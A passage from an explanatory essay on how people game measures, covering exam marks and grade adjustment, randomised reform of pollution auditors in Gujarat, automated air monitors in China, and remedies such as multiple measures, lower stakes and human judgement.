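At an exposure of 3, employers almost ignore the marks, so pupils have little reason to drill. If the exam board cuts exposure to 1, each unit of technique adds a third as many marks, but employers pay five times as much for each mark, so drill rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The board would have to cut exposure below 1/3 to make pupils drill less than they did at the start. When marks decide places instead, every cut in exposure reduces drill.

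Gans and Kominers give the same condition for the price case in general, which is that partial purification raises gaming exactly when gameable variation dominates the measure. In the example, it dominates whenever *e* is greater than 1.

A measure can be more informative even when people game it more. Employers learn more about ability at an exposure of 1 than at 3, even though pupils drill more at 1, because every pupil drills by the same amount. If pupils differed in gaming ability, the extra drill could cancel some of the benefit of the clean-up.

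Gans and Kominers also find that gaming can sometimes improve the matching of people to positions, in which case a perfect measure is not the best one for matching. This depends on whether the gap between one prize and the next grows or shrinks towards the top. Their results are theoretical, but they suggest that a lender should expect more gaming after a half-finished reform of its credit score, while a foundation with ten grants to award should expect less.

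Even a complete correction may deal with only one kind of gaming. Students can raise their average by taking easy courses, and departments can attract students by marking generously. A college could correct for this by comparing the marks of students who took the same two courses. If they average 10 marks more in one, the college subtracts 10 from every mark in that course. Gans and Kominers, in *What Does A Grade Mean?*, find that an exact adjustment of this kind removes the direct incentive to choose easier courses and one cause of grade inflation, but leaves other ways to manipulate grades. The adjustment is harder with ordinary letter grades because, if each course sets its own cut-offs, the college can't tell from the grades alone whether a course is difficult or its teacher is strict.

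### Who takes the measurement

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from an experiment on pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a reform at 473 plants over two years.

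A lottery decided which plants joined the reform. Each of those plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians measured a random sample of the same plants again. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

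This is unusually good evidence, because the experiment had a random control group, an independent comparison measure and a direct measure of the target. It doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, since the plants got every part at once. Random assignment without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less. The method also depends on technicians not taking bribes, which may be harder to guarantee in a permanent national scheme than in a two-year study.

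Local officials in China had reason to report clean air because their superiors judged them partly by pollution figures. In the early 2010s the central government removed people from part of the reporting process by introducing automatic monitors that sent their readings to it directly. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues compared readings from just before and just after automation at 654 monitoring stations. Reported concentrations of PM10, a type of fine dust, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher.

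Nobody randomised the dates of automation, so something else could have changed on the same days. But cities automated at different times, and it is hard to believe that pollution really jumped in each one on the very day it automated. The old figures had also misled the public, since people searched online more often for face masks and air filters once the new ones appeared.

Automating an air monitor protects its readings only after the air has entered the machine. Officials in Xi'an blocked the intakes of some monitors with cotton gauze to lower the readings, and a court convicted them in 2017.

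### More measures and lower stakes

If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's result, no other subject affects it. Manheim argues that even a rough measure of the neglected subjects, such as the time spent on art, can reduce the pressure to drop them. Several measures can also be harder to game than one if raising them requires different kinds of effort.

Additional measures help less if people can game them all in the same way. A teacher willing to alter an arithmetic paper can alter a science paper too. More tests also take up more lesson time, and a complicated formula may leave honest teachers unsure what to do.

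Changing the measures regularly gives people less time to learn how to game them, but it makes results harder to compare from year to year. It can also serve the scorer's own interests. Critics of American university rankings suspect that publishers adjust their formulas partly because changes in the rankings sell more copies.

Lowering the stakes reduces the reward for every kind of gaming, and so does committing to a rule that responds less to the score. Manheim suggests using a measure as a minimum standard rather than something to maximise. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a reasonable target has less reason to steal colleagues' customers than one who must sell more than everyone else. But bonuses for reaching a threshold led the managers at Heinz to move shipments between years. A minimum standard probably works best when most people can meet it comfortably, so that few are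 close to it.

Stakes can also rise after the scorer has promised to keep them low. Manheim describes a reading check for six-year-olds in English schools that began as a way to find children who needed help and soon became a way to judge their teachers. A limit can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines scheduled them as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may have worked more than before.

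Before using a measure, the scorer can ask people to imagine how they would game it, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". The Nairobi study gives some reason to think this can help, since a rule based on guesses about how people would respond captured most of the simulated benefit for predicting income. But the scorer may respond to every loophole with another rule. A school system could end up prescribing exactly how teachers spend their time, which would prevent good teachers from finding better methods.

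### Using judgement instead

A person can notice things that a formula leaves out. A programmer who writes quick but careless code scores well on a count of finished tasks, but colleagues can tell that the code is careless. Manheim therefore recommends combining numbers with human judgement and peer review.

People can also game a judge by flattering her or looking busy when she is around. If colleagues compete for a fixed pool of bonuses, they have a reason to mark one another down. Peer review also takes time away from other work, and people who receive poor ratings may reasonably suspect favouritism.

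A supervisor's judgement can become less informative as the stakes rise, just as a test score can. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel (1996) in which a firm relies on a supervisor's reports about its workers. When the firm ties more pay to those reports, it motivates workers but learns less about who suits the job, because the supervisor's favouritism affects what he reports.

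Expert judgement is also less accurate than many people expect. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts clearly did better in only a small minority of studies. But patients rarely have a reason to game a formula that predicts their illness, so the comparison shows how well formulas do when nobody games them. A formula that loses much of its accuracy to gaming could be less accurate than a fair-minded expert.

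A scorer can use a measure to decide what to inspect, as Shopify's head of engineering did by checking what the heaviest token users were doing. An education authority could likewise send inspectors to schools whose marks had risen unusually fast, and wait for their reports before rewarding or punishing anyone. A false score would then not earn a reward by itself, but inspectors cost more than tests and could visit only some of the schools.
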